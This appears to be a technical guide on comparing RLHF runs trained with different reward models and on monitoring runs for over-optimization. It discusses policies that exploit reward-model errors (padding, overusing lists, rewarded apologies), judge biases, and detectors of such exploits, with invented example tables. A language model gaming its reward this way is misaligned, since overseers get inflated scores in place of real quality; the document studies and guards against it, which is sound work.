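
Shifting or stretching the reward model's scores does not affect harm-aware accuracy, because the policy's average score changes in the same way as the scores it is compared with. If β stays fixed, rescaling the scores does change the standard deviation divided by β, but it also changes the ideal policy, so the quantity reflects a real difference between the runs.

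Researchers have designed some distances between reward functions that ignore changes that don't affect how policies are ranked. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) notes that these methods assume access to the true reward, which RLHF lacks. An engineer can still rule out reward models with low accuracy, preferably measured on new comparisons between the starting policy's responses, and then check that the remaining models give those responses clearly different rewards relative to β. The correlations found so far are too weak for the engineer to choose among the models that pass without training a policy on each.

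## How to compare runs that used different reward models

Runs that used different reward models produce reward curves in different units. To compare the resulting policies, an engineer can ignore the curves and score every policy's responses with the same measure, one that none of the runs optimized. The usual choices are a held-out reward model, a win rate, accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, and a plot of quality against KL divergence. Each can favour a run for reasons other than quality.

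### A held-out reward model

Every policy answers the same prompts, and a reward model h that no run trained against scores all the responses. For policies A and B, the result is the average over prompts of

h(x, y_A) − h(x, y_B).

The offset of h cancels, and both policies are scored in the same unit, though that unit is still arbitrary. The engineer can also report the share of prompts on which A's response scores higher, which doesn't depend on the unit. The method takes little compute because each response needs only one pass through the reward model.

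Its main weakness is bias toward runs whose own reward model is related to h. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5, an open language model, with five different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each pretrained version into five reward models, using a different seed for each. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Each then selected the response it scored highest from several samples, and the others scored that response. Reward models built on the same pretrained version as the selecting model gave higher scores than those built on a different version.

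Shared preference data causes a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their PPO policies with a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, and with PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those comparisons. The two evaluations mostly agreed, but the one with PaLM 2 showed more over-optimization, with win rates that fell as the KL divergence grew. If an evaluator shares preference data with only one of two runs, it will probably score that run too high.

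A reward model's base model affects its scores even when the preference data is identical. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) used ten leading reward models to score single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom more than those built on Gemma, which favoured words about love and friendship. The difference also appeared in reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on the same data. They did not test full responses, but their result is a reason to avoid scoring the runs with a Llama-based reward model when only one of them was trained with one.

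Averaging several reward models helps only if their errors differ. In the helpfulness data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of answers were lists. After training against an average of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, about half of the policy's answers were lists, so a panel of such models would have rewarded the overuse of lists.

### Win rates

A win rate has a natural zero and unit, since 50% means that a judge prefers the two policies equally often. The opponent can be the other run's policy or a fixed model such as the common starting policy. With a fixed opponent, adding a tenth run requires one new set of comparisons instead of nine. But a weak opponent makes differences between policies look small. If two policies beat it 95% and 97% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the better one would win 63% of direct comparisons.

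Human judges are the most direct standard for human preference, but Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, consider live human evaluation too costly to use during model development. Language models are much cheaper judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgements for five judges released in 2026. A thousand judgements are enough to compare two policies on 500 prompts, with each pair of responses shown in both orders.

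Such judges can respond to features other than quality. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that they tend to favour models trained on their own output. The study fine-tuned small "student" models on 30,000 responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the same three models as judges. Its measure of this bias, the leakage score, would be 20% if each judge gave its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gave that student 40%. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the score averaged 23.6% with one student model and 27.9% with another, while for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was close to zero. These students learned by imitating responses directly, so the effect may be smaller in RLHF. Still, if a language model labelled one run's preference data, a model from another family is a safer judge.

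Judges can also be biased toward length and formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs where the ideal verdict was a tie. In one set, one response was a longer version of the other. In another set, both responses had the same content, but one used markdown formatting. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer or formatted response than the other, on a scale from −1 to 1.

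| Judge | Bias toward longer responses | Bias toward markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.10 |

People also preferred markdown, but only weakly. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted response 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

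Biases change from one generation of judges to the next, so an engineer has to measure the bias of the particular judge. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored padded answers higher, while all five of their 2026 judges scored them lower. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 of the newer judges' verdicts beyond what repeating the question would change, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two judges from 2024. An emotional tone still affected the newer judges' verdicts.

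Reward models and LLM judges have similar weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that a strong Skywork reward model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were both highly susceptible to several biases. A policy may have learned to exploit a bias that its reward model shares with the judge, in which case the judge would overrate its outputs too.

### Comparing at equal length

Length alone can change a win rate substantially. On AlpacaEval, which compares models with a fixed opponent on 805 instructions, Dubois and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it to be detailed.

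Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit the judge's verdicts with

P(win) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / s) + instruction term).

The model term represents the general difference in quality, and the instruction term represents how difficult each instruction is. The coefficient φ measures the effect of length, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh flattens out, very large differences in length add little. Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected win rate. With this correction, the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates shrank to 41.9–51.6%, and the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

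The regression can fail when a policy always writes long answers, because it cannot separate the effect of answer quality on wins from the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both short and long answers from every model.

*ODIN* (2024) compares policies at equal length more directly. It introduces a reward model with one output for quality and another for length, and uses only the quality output in reinforcement learning. To compare it with an ordinary reward model, the experimenters trained many policies with each, using different hyperparameters. All the policies started from Vicuna-7B, whose answers averaged 220 tokens. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts, in both orders. An answer won only if it won in one order and won or tied in the other. The result was

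win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / prompts.

With 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties, the win score is 70. A policy that won every comparison would score 150, so the score is not a percentage.

The experimenters evaluated up to three checkpoints per run: step 500, the last step, and the one with the highest reward on evaluation prompts. They plotted each checkpoint's win score against its average answer length. The upper edge of the plotted points, called the Pareto front, shows the best score each reward model achieved at each length. A policy that raises its score only by writing longer answers moves right along the front without raising it. The new reward model had the higher front at all lengths from 210 tokens up. Eight students who compared policies with similar answer lengths also preferred the ones trained with the new reward model.

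A front consists of the best results from many noisy runs, so trying more settings tends to raise it. *ODIN* tried more settings for the ordinary reward model, which makes the result more convincing. The plot does not control for other features, such as markdown.

### Accuracy on checkable tasks

When a program can check the answers, accuracy has a fixed zero and unit and needs no judge. Measuring it takes little compute beyond generating the responses, but it covers only part of what RLHF is meant to improve. At an average length of 230 tokens, *ODIN*'s policies scored 49.86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and those trained with the ordinary reward model scored 49.85%. The starting model had scored 49.81%. MMLU therefore did not show the difference that the students noticed.

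Accuracy also tends to be higher for runs that trained on tasks similar to the ones being tested. If only one run's prompts included mathematics problems, a higher mathematics score for that run is weak evidence that its reward model was better.

### Quality plotted against KL divergence

A plot of quality against KL divergence shows how much each run improved for a given distance from the reference policy. Quality must still be measured by one of the methods above, and the runs must share a reference policy. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to near convergence for each KL coefficient and plotted one point per policy. Using checkpoints from a single run takes less compute, but a policy in the middle of training may not have reached the highest reward possible at its KL divergence.

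Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence gives consistent trends within one optimization method but is misleading for comparing methods. At equal KL divergence, best-of-n sampling looks much better than reinforcement learning, yet their reinforcement learning runs reached a higher peak gold reward. They calculated the KL divergence for best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this formula gives only an upper bound. PPO usually moves the policy much further than best-of-n does.

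KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including those that don't affect quality. If the reference policy begins half of its answers with "Sure" and the new policy begins all of them that way, the KL divergence rises by log 2, or 0.69 nats, even if the answers are equally good. One algorithm may cause more such changes than another. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked more alike when they plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL divergence. That comparison works only when both methods use the same reward model.

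Two policies can also look the same on a plot of training reward against KL divergence and still differ in quality. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a new algorithm, using the same reward model for both. The rewards and KL divergences were similar, but GPT-4o mini preferred the new algorithm's answers at every KL coefficient tested. They used only 32 prompts per dataset, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

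### Five reward systems and three metrics

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, had to compare runs with five different rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with GRPO to study how to divide a fixed amount of compute among generating answers, updating the policy and running the reward model. The sparse reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The structured reward added terms for formatting, and the dense reward gave partial credit on a scale from −1 to 1. The proxy process reward combined correctness with a reasoning score that takes little compute to calculate, and the fifth reward came from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

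Wilhelm and Kao state that raw rewards from these systems are not directly comparable because their scales differ. They therefore report three metrics: the native reward that each run optimized, a min-max normalized reward, and a common measure of accuracy. The normalized reward is

(R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R),

where the lowest and highest values come from runs with the same reward system and the same compute budget. The formula subtracts one constant and divides by another, so it preserves the order of runs within a system. But it also gives the best run in every system a 1 and the worst a 0, however good or bad they are.

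An invented example shows the problem:

| Reward system | Native reward | Normalized reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| P | 2.5 | 0.5 | 52% |
| P | 3.0 | 1 | 54% |
| Q | 0.60 | 0 | 68% |
| Q | 0.65 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Q | 0.70 | 1 | 72% |

The best run under P has a higher normalized reward than the middle run under Q, although its accuracy is 16 points lower. Normalized rewards also depend on which other runs are in the set. If the set included a failed run under P with a native reward of 0, the normalized reward of the run at 2.0 would rise from 0 to 0.67 without any change in its policy.

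Wilhelm and Kao's measurements on trained policies also disagreed. They tested 3-billion-parameter policies on 250 problems each from the GSM8K and MATH-500 benchmarks. For three of the reward systems, they also had the same judge score reasoning quality. The judge columns show policies from settings with low, medium and high numbers of updates.

| Reward | Best accuracy | Judge, low | Judge, medium | Judge, high |
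|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 70.8% | | | |
| Structured | 69.8% | | | |
| Dense | 70.2% | 0.757 | 0.780 | 0.759 |
| Proxy process reward | 70.8% | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.749 |
| Process reward model | 71.4% | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.746 |

For the three systems with judge scores, accuracy was highest at the high setting, but the judge preferred the medium one. The judge also ranked these systems in the opposite order from accuracy, with the dense reward first and the process reward model last. However, all five accuracies lie within 1.6 points of each other, and an accuracy of about 71% on 500 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Given this margin and the small number of training seeds, the study cannot establish which reward system produces the most accurate policy. The judge's consistent preference for the medium setting is better evidence that the choice of metric can change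 which run looks best.

### A protocol for comparing runs

1. **Fix the prompts and sampling settings.** All policies answer the same prompts, which no run used for training, with the same system prompt, temperature and token limit.
2. **Choose the yardsticks before looking at results.** Use at least two that are likely to make different errors, such as a language model judge and a held-out reward model. Check that neither shares preference data, labels or a base model with only one of the runs.
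3. **Save several checkpoints of each run.** If the runs share an algorithm and a reference policy, compare checkpoints with similar KL divergences. Otherwise, compare each run's best checkpoint, using separate prompts to select it so that lucky results do not count twice.
4. **Train with several seeds.** This is the most expensive step. One PPO run in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) took 32 GPUs about 48 hours, so three seeds for each of two reward models would take about 9,200 GPU-hours. If the question is which recipe for training reward models is better, the reward models need new seeds too.
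5. **Control for order and length.** Show each pair to the judge in both orders, report average lengths, and repeat the comparison at similar lengths.
6. **Report confidence intervals.** For a win rate w on n prompts, the 95% margin is about 1.96 · √(w(1 − w)/n). Near 50%, this is 17 points for 32 prompts, 5 points for 400 and 2 points for 2,000. It does not include variation between training seeds. Asking about each pair in both orders does not double n, because the two verdicts concern the same responses.

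Suppose that run A ends at a training reward of 6.1 and run B at 2.3. Both use PPO and start from the same supervised model, but their reward models differ. The engineer trains three seeds of each and obtains these averages:

| Measurement | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training reward | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Starting policy's score under the run's reward model | 4.9 | −1.0 |
| KL divergence | 38 nats | 21 nats |
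| Average response length | 410 tokens | 270 tokens |
| Win rate against the starting policy | 57% | 66% |

Subtracting the starting scores gives gains of 1.2 and 3.3 points, but these are still in different units, so the engineer compares the policies directly. Each of the three pairs of policies answers its own set of 500 prompts, and a judge unrelated to either reward model prefers run B's answers on 58%, 61% and 57% of them. The average is 58.7%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. With only three values, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from 53.5% to 63.8%. The interval excludes 50% and reflects both the choice of prompts and the variation between seeds.

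Run B's responses are shorter, so a judge that penalizes padding could have produced this result. To check, the engineer takes earlier checkpoints of run A whose responses average 280 tokens and whose KL divergence is 20 nats. Run B's final policies still win 56% of 1,500 comparisons against them, with a margin of error of 2.5 points from the sampling of prompts. A held-out reward model, trained from a different base model on different preference data, also scores run B's responses higher on 57% of prompts.

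The engineer should therefore choose run B for requests like those in the test. On 500 mathematics problems, run A gets 61% right and run B 62%, a difference well within the margin of error, so the engineer can't tell from this result which run is better at mathematics.

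## What can be monitored during a run

Monitoring a run lets an engineer stop it when it goes wrong, rather than discover the problem by comparing finished policies after the compute has been spent. The engineer can plot quantities that training already computes at every step. This takes almost no extra work, but several of these quantities depend on the reward model that the policy may be exploiting. Checking the policy periodically with an independent judge takes more work but gives better evidence.

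### Signals at every step

Lambert gives illustrative healthy ranges for the metrics usually monitored, but warns that they vary with model size, task and algorithm. The table also includes group spread and truncation, for which he gives no range.

| Signal | Lambert's range | Fault it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score minus the run's starting score | Steady rise, without spikes or oscillation | Reward bug, unsuitable learning rate | Exploitation of the reward model |
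| Spread of scores within a group, share of groups with no spread | | Prompts too easy or too hard, near-identical responses | Whether the responses are good |
| KL divergence | Gradual rise from 0 to between 2 and 5; unhealthy above 10 or stuck at 0 | Policy changing too fast or not at all | Whether the change is an improvement |
| Entropy | Slow fall; unhealthy if it crashes to 0 | Collapse onto a few responses | One trick in varied wording |
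| Response length | Stable or slightly rising | Padding | Exploits that leave length unchanged |
| Clip fraction | 5% to 30%; unhealthy at 0% or above 50% | Updates too small or too large | Whether updates go in a good direction |
| Value loss (PPO only) | Falling | Value function that isn't learning | Errors in the reward itself |
| Share of truncated responses | | Token limit too low, endless text | Padding that fits within the limit |

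Subtracting the starting policy's score from later scores removes the reward model's constant offset, but the result still depends on that model's scale. Scoring the same prompts each time prevents changes in the prompt mix from affecting the reward curve.

The share of groups with no spread in reward depends on the group size as well as the policy. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, all 8 answers in a group are correct 43% of the time, but all 64 are correct only 0.1% of the time. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open training recipe from Amazon with seven reinforcement learning stages, which used 16 answers per problem for reasoning and 64 for coding. One threshold for the share of groups with no spread would not fit both of those stages. A learned reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so when one is used, a group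 with no spread suggests identical responses or a capped reward.

GRPO's advantages keep their size when the spread shrinks, so the spread is worth logging before the division by the standard deviation.

Filtering prompts during training also affects the reward curve. In the reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues kept only groups with a mean reward above 0 and at most 0.8. A mean logged after this filter cannot exceed 0.8, and it may stay level while the policy improves, because harder problems replace those the policy now solves reliably.

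Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Lambert expects it to fall slowly, but a rise does not by itself mean that something is wrong. In the Rufus-Air stage that taught the model to search the web, entropy rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the held-out pass rate improved. Without a KL penalty, it reached 1.12.

Response length is just as ambiguous. In the instruction-following stage, responses shrank from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600 while the reward rose. In the coding stage, responses grew longer while accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, improved.

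The coding stage also shows why truncation matters. At first, 11% to 28% of the responses in each batch hit the 64,000-token limit, and Chang and colleagues left these out of the loss. At step 23 they doubled the limit, and truncation fell below 0.1%. The mean reward had risen from 0.26 to 0.34 before the change, and it reached 0.42 by step 34. Part of that later increase may have come directly from answers that the old limit would have cut off.

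The clip fraction is the share of tokens affected by clipping in PPO and GRPO, which can reuse a batch for several updates. Both methods divide each token's probability under the current policy by its probability when the response was generated. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it has moved more than about 10% to 20% from 1. A clip fraction of 0% can mean that the code compares the wrong probabilities, but Lambert notes that clipping also never activates when each batch gets a single update, because the ratio is then exactly 1. The reasoning stage of Rufus-Air clips one ratio per response, at 0.1% to 0.2% from 1, so its clip fraction is not comparable with a per-token one.

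Value loss is in squared score units, so tripling every score multiplies the loss by nine. If rewards average 5 and the value function starts near 0, this offset alone adds about 25 to the squared error. A steep early fall in the loss may therefore show only that the value function has learned the reward model's offset. Dividing the loss by the variance of the returns (the totals that the value function predicts) removes the unit.

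### Why KL thresholds do not carry over

A KL divergence of 10 nats can be a warning sign in one setup and normal in another. A panel may show the total for a response or the average per token, as in the plots of Tamber and colleagues. A total of 10 nats averages 0.2 nats per token over a 50-token summary but 0.01 over a 1,000-token answer.

How far a policy moves from the reference policy also depends on the reward model. In Tamber and colleagues' runs, which used normalized scores and the same KL coefficients, policies trained with the ordinary reward model tended to move furthest, and those trained with the version most hardened against manipulated text moved least.

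The reference policy can change between stages too. In the search stage of Rufus-Air, the KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of that stage, which had already been through five stages of reinforcement learning. The measured divergence can therefore be small even when the policy is far from the original model.

A KL threshold is most useful when earlier runs with the same reward model, algorithm and KL coefficient have shown the KL divergence at which quality begins to fall.

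### Checks on held-out prompts

The last stage of Rufus-Air used a learned reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF. Chang and colleagues monitored the training reward, the response length and, every five steps, the mean score on held-out prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests. The same Skywork model scored the responses to both sets of prompts. The Arena-Hard scores could show whether the policy was improving only on HH-RLHF prompts, but they were unlikely to show whether it was exploiting Skywork's errors, because a policy that does so also scores well on new prompts.

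The levels of the two curves are not comparable either. Skywork gives preferred responses an average score of −4.23 in HH-RLHF and 17.06 in another dataset, Arena Human Preference. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking datasets by such scores because the scores have no shared zero. Yet their length penalty depends on where zero falls. It lowers the score of an overlong response only if the raw score is positive, so adding a constant to every Skywork score would change which overlong responses lose reward.

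Chang and colleagues released the checkpoint from iteration 29 without stating how they chose it. As independent evidence of its quality, win rates on Arena-Hard v2, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the three other benchmarks they report for this run changed by at most 1.3 points. The released policy is therefore better than the starting one on the Arena-Hard prompts, but an earlier checkpoint might have been even better.

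In the coding stage, Chang and colleagues tracked accuracy on LiveCodeBench and kept the checkpoint where it peaked, at 75.9%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because it is the maximum of several noisy scores.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose a simple stopping rule that ends a run after two consecutive drops in a held-out score and keeps the best checkpoint. In 60% of their simulated RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it rose throughout, apart from noise. The rule caught 99.3% of the declining runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss caught only 38.3% of the declining runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones.

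More noise in the held-out score makes the rule less reliable:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Declining runs caught | Healthy runs stopped | Stopped runs that were declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 97.6% | 2.9% | 96.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.9% | 7.2% | 91.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.4% | 11.6% | 85.3% |
| 0.12 | 69.6% | 14.0% | 81.1% |

Frequent checks save more compute. Checking after every 5% of a run saved 24.1% of the planned compute, while checking after every 30% saved 0.7%, because few checks remained after the peak.

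Real runs would probably produce more false alarms, because the simulated healthy runs never level off. If quality is flat and scores differ only by independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a 1 in 6 chance of being in falling order. Over ten checks, the rule would stop such a run 77% of the time. This does little harm if the policy has stopped improving for good, but if the plateau is temporary, the rule ends the run too early. Requiring the total drop to exceed the measurement error reduces this risk.

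At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, a language model judge is cheap enough for regular checks.

### Reading samples and small human audits

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts in addition to the reward model's score. An audit of 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it can detect only large changes in win rate and is more useful for finding new kinds of error.

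In the earlier example of a rare trick, the mean gold reward was highest in the row where 6.4% of responses used the trick. Someone who reads 50 random responses at that point has a 96% chance of seeing it, compared with 58% when only 1.7% of responses use it. Reading the highest-scoring responses works much better. The trick scores 6 and ordinary responses then average about 0.5, so nearly all the top responses in a large batch would use it.

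Reading individual responses can also explain an ambiguous average. In the search stage of Rufus-Air, the average number of tool calls per question fell and then rose, and the rise could have meant wasted effort. Chang and colleagues looked at individual attempts and found that the policy had learned to use long searches more successfully. Attempts with more than 45 calls rose from 49 to 133, and the share of these that succeeded rose from 24% to 43%.

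### Can the reward and KL curves show the decline?

Bajaj (2026) argues in *Evaluation Blindness* that the reward and KL curves together give no sign of over-optimization, because the reward rises as it should and the KL divergence stays within its limit. Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for cases where a system is failing but every measurement in use gives values that a healthy system could also produce. Bajaj relies on the experiments of Gao and colleagues and adds no new ones.

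"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits gold reward during RL with the formula d(α − β_fit ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Suppose two runs reach a KL divergence of 50 nats with the same proxy reward of 3.5, and α is 0.5 in both. If β_fit is 0.2 in the first run, its gold reward has already fallen from a peak of 0.90 to 0.77. If β_fit is 0.15 in the second, its gold reward is 1.46 and still rising. The plots of proxy reward against KL divergence could be identical for both runs, so no rule based on those plots alone could tell the runs apart.

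However, the experiments support less than Bajaj concludes from them. Gao and colleagues used a reward model as their gold standard, whereas Bajaj describes that standard as human preference. Most of their runs also had no KL penalty, so they are weak evidence that quality falls while a penalty keeps the KL divergence within a limit.

The argument also does not apply to everything an engineer can log. Bajaj distinguishes structural blindness, where no available signal could reveal the failure, from incidental blindness, where a suitable check exists but nobody has set it up. Many known cases of over-optimization involve incidental blindness. A stronger judge revealed the decline in Yang and colleagues' medical run, and reading a few summaries was enough to reveal it in Huang and colleagues' over-optimized policies.

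Bajaj also says that standard training metrics miss mode collapse, in which a policy narrows to a few kinds of response. But Lambert's list of standard panels includes entropy, which reveals severe collapse. A policy that keeps rewording one template might still go undetected.

A bug in TRL's GRPO code was harder to detect. With one setting, the KL correction used an average over the whole response instead of a separate probability ratio for each token. According to Bajaj, the loss and reward looked normal, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification. Even a held-out judge might have missed it, because a policy can improve despite a flawed KL term.

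### Detectors that need no gold labels

Some methods check a model's internal states for signs of over-optimization. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, keeping information that predicts preferences and discarding as much of the rest as possible. Their detector measures how far a response lies from the supervised model's responses in this compressed space.

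The detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance along each direction in standard deviations. Suppose the supervised model's responses have a standard deviation of 0.5 along one axis and 2 along another, with no correlation. A shift of 2 units is four standard deviations on the first axis but only one on the second. If the responses follow a normal distribution, the squared distance exceeds 9.21 for 1% of them. The detector therefore flags the first shift, which has a squared distance of 16, but not the second, which has a squared distance of 1.

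Monitoring can track the share of the policy's responses that the detector flags. At a threshold of 1%, the detector should flag about 5 in 512 responses from the supervised model, so a share well above 1% for the policy suggests a problem. The false alarm rate for the trained policy can differ from 1%, because its good responses may also differ from the supervised model's.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea with four language models and 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploiting the reward model lay much further out than normal ones. The labels were based on common, known patterns, so this is weaker evidence that the detector would catch a new kind of exploit. Ordinary reward models did not show the same separation, so using the method requires training an InfoRM model.

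Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty during training. With Llama2-7B, policies trained with the penalty won 39.2% of harmlessness comparisons against policies trained without it and lost 16.3%. On helpfulness, they won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. However, a policy trained to keep the distance small may learn exploits that don't increase it, which would make the distance less useful for detecting them.

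The policy's own hidden states may contain a similar signal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. The paper compares hidden states for eight over-optimized responses and eight normal ones and finds clear differences, but sixteen examples are too few to establish a detection rate. The hidden states for the same response also changed considerably during training, so a detector fitted at one step might not work at a later one.

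Disagreement between several reward models may also be a warning sign, once the engineer has subtracted each model's score at the start of the run from its later scores. This check misses errors that all the models share. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, for example, all the reward models overvalued lists.

A stress test before the run can show how easy a reward model is to fool. Tamber and colleagues took rejected responses and made small random changes, such as swapping letters or deleting words, keeping the changes that raised the score. Within 512 steps, 93.3% of the rejected responses outscored the preferred one under an ordinary reward model, compared with 62.7% under a hardened one. The hardening helped much less when the edits replaced words with plausible alternatives, with rates of 99.3% for the ordinary model and 97.0% for the hardened one.

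Tamber and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter policies with ordinary and hardened reward models. At a KL coefficient of 0.01, a language model judge preferred the policy trained with the most hardened reward model in 46.5% of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary one in 42.5%. The stress test therefore correctly predicted which policy the judge would prefer more often, but a large difference in robustness corresponded to only a small difference between the policies.

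### When to stop: an invented log

Suppose an engineer trains a policy with GRPO. Every 100 steps, an independent judge compares the current policy's answers with the starting policy's on the same 1,000 held-out prompts. Before the run, the engineer decides to stop if the win rate drops twice in a row and the total drop from the best win rate exceeds twice its standard error, which is about 4.3 points here.

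| Step | Mean score | Spread within groups | KL divergence (nats) | Length (tokens) | Truncated | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 | 1.10 | 0 | 240 | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | −0.1 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 250 | 1% | 57% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 3.5 | 265 | 1% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 6 | 300 | 1% | 66% |
| 400 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 9 | 365 | 2% | 64% |
| 450 | 2.7 | 0.50 | 11 | 405 | 3% | 61% |
| 600 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 18 | 560 | 9% | 51% |

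The mean score rises smoothly and gives no reason to stop. At step 400, the win rate has dropped by 2 points, which could be noise. But responses have become 22% longer in 100 steps, and the spread within groups has fallen to about half its starting value. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the smaller spread also weakens it, which fits the faster rise in KL divergence. These changes justify an extra check at step 450, though they don't prove that quality is falling.

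That check shows a second consecutive drop, to 5 points below the best score, so the engineer stops the run. The row for step 600 shows that, had the run continued, the score would have risen another 0.8 points and the policy would have lost almost all its advantage over the starting policy.

A judge that penalizes length could have caused the drop, so the engineer reads the 20 highest-scoring responses from step 450. Most end by restating the answer. The engineer then compares the checkpoints from steps 200, 300 and 400 on new prompts and keeps the best one. Before restarting, the engineer adds comparisons to the reward model's training data in which the preferred answer lacks the restatement.
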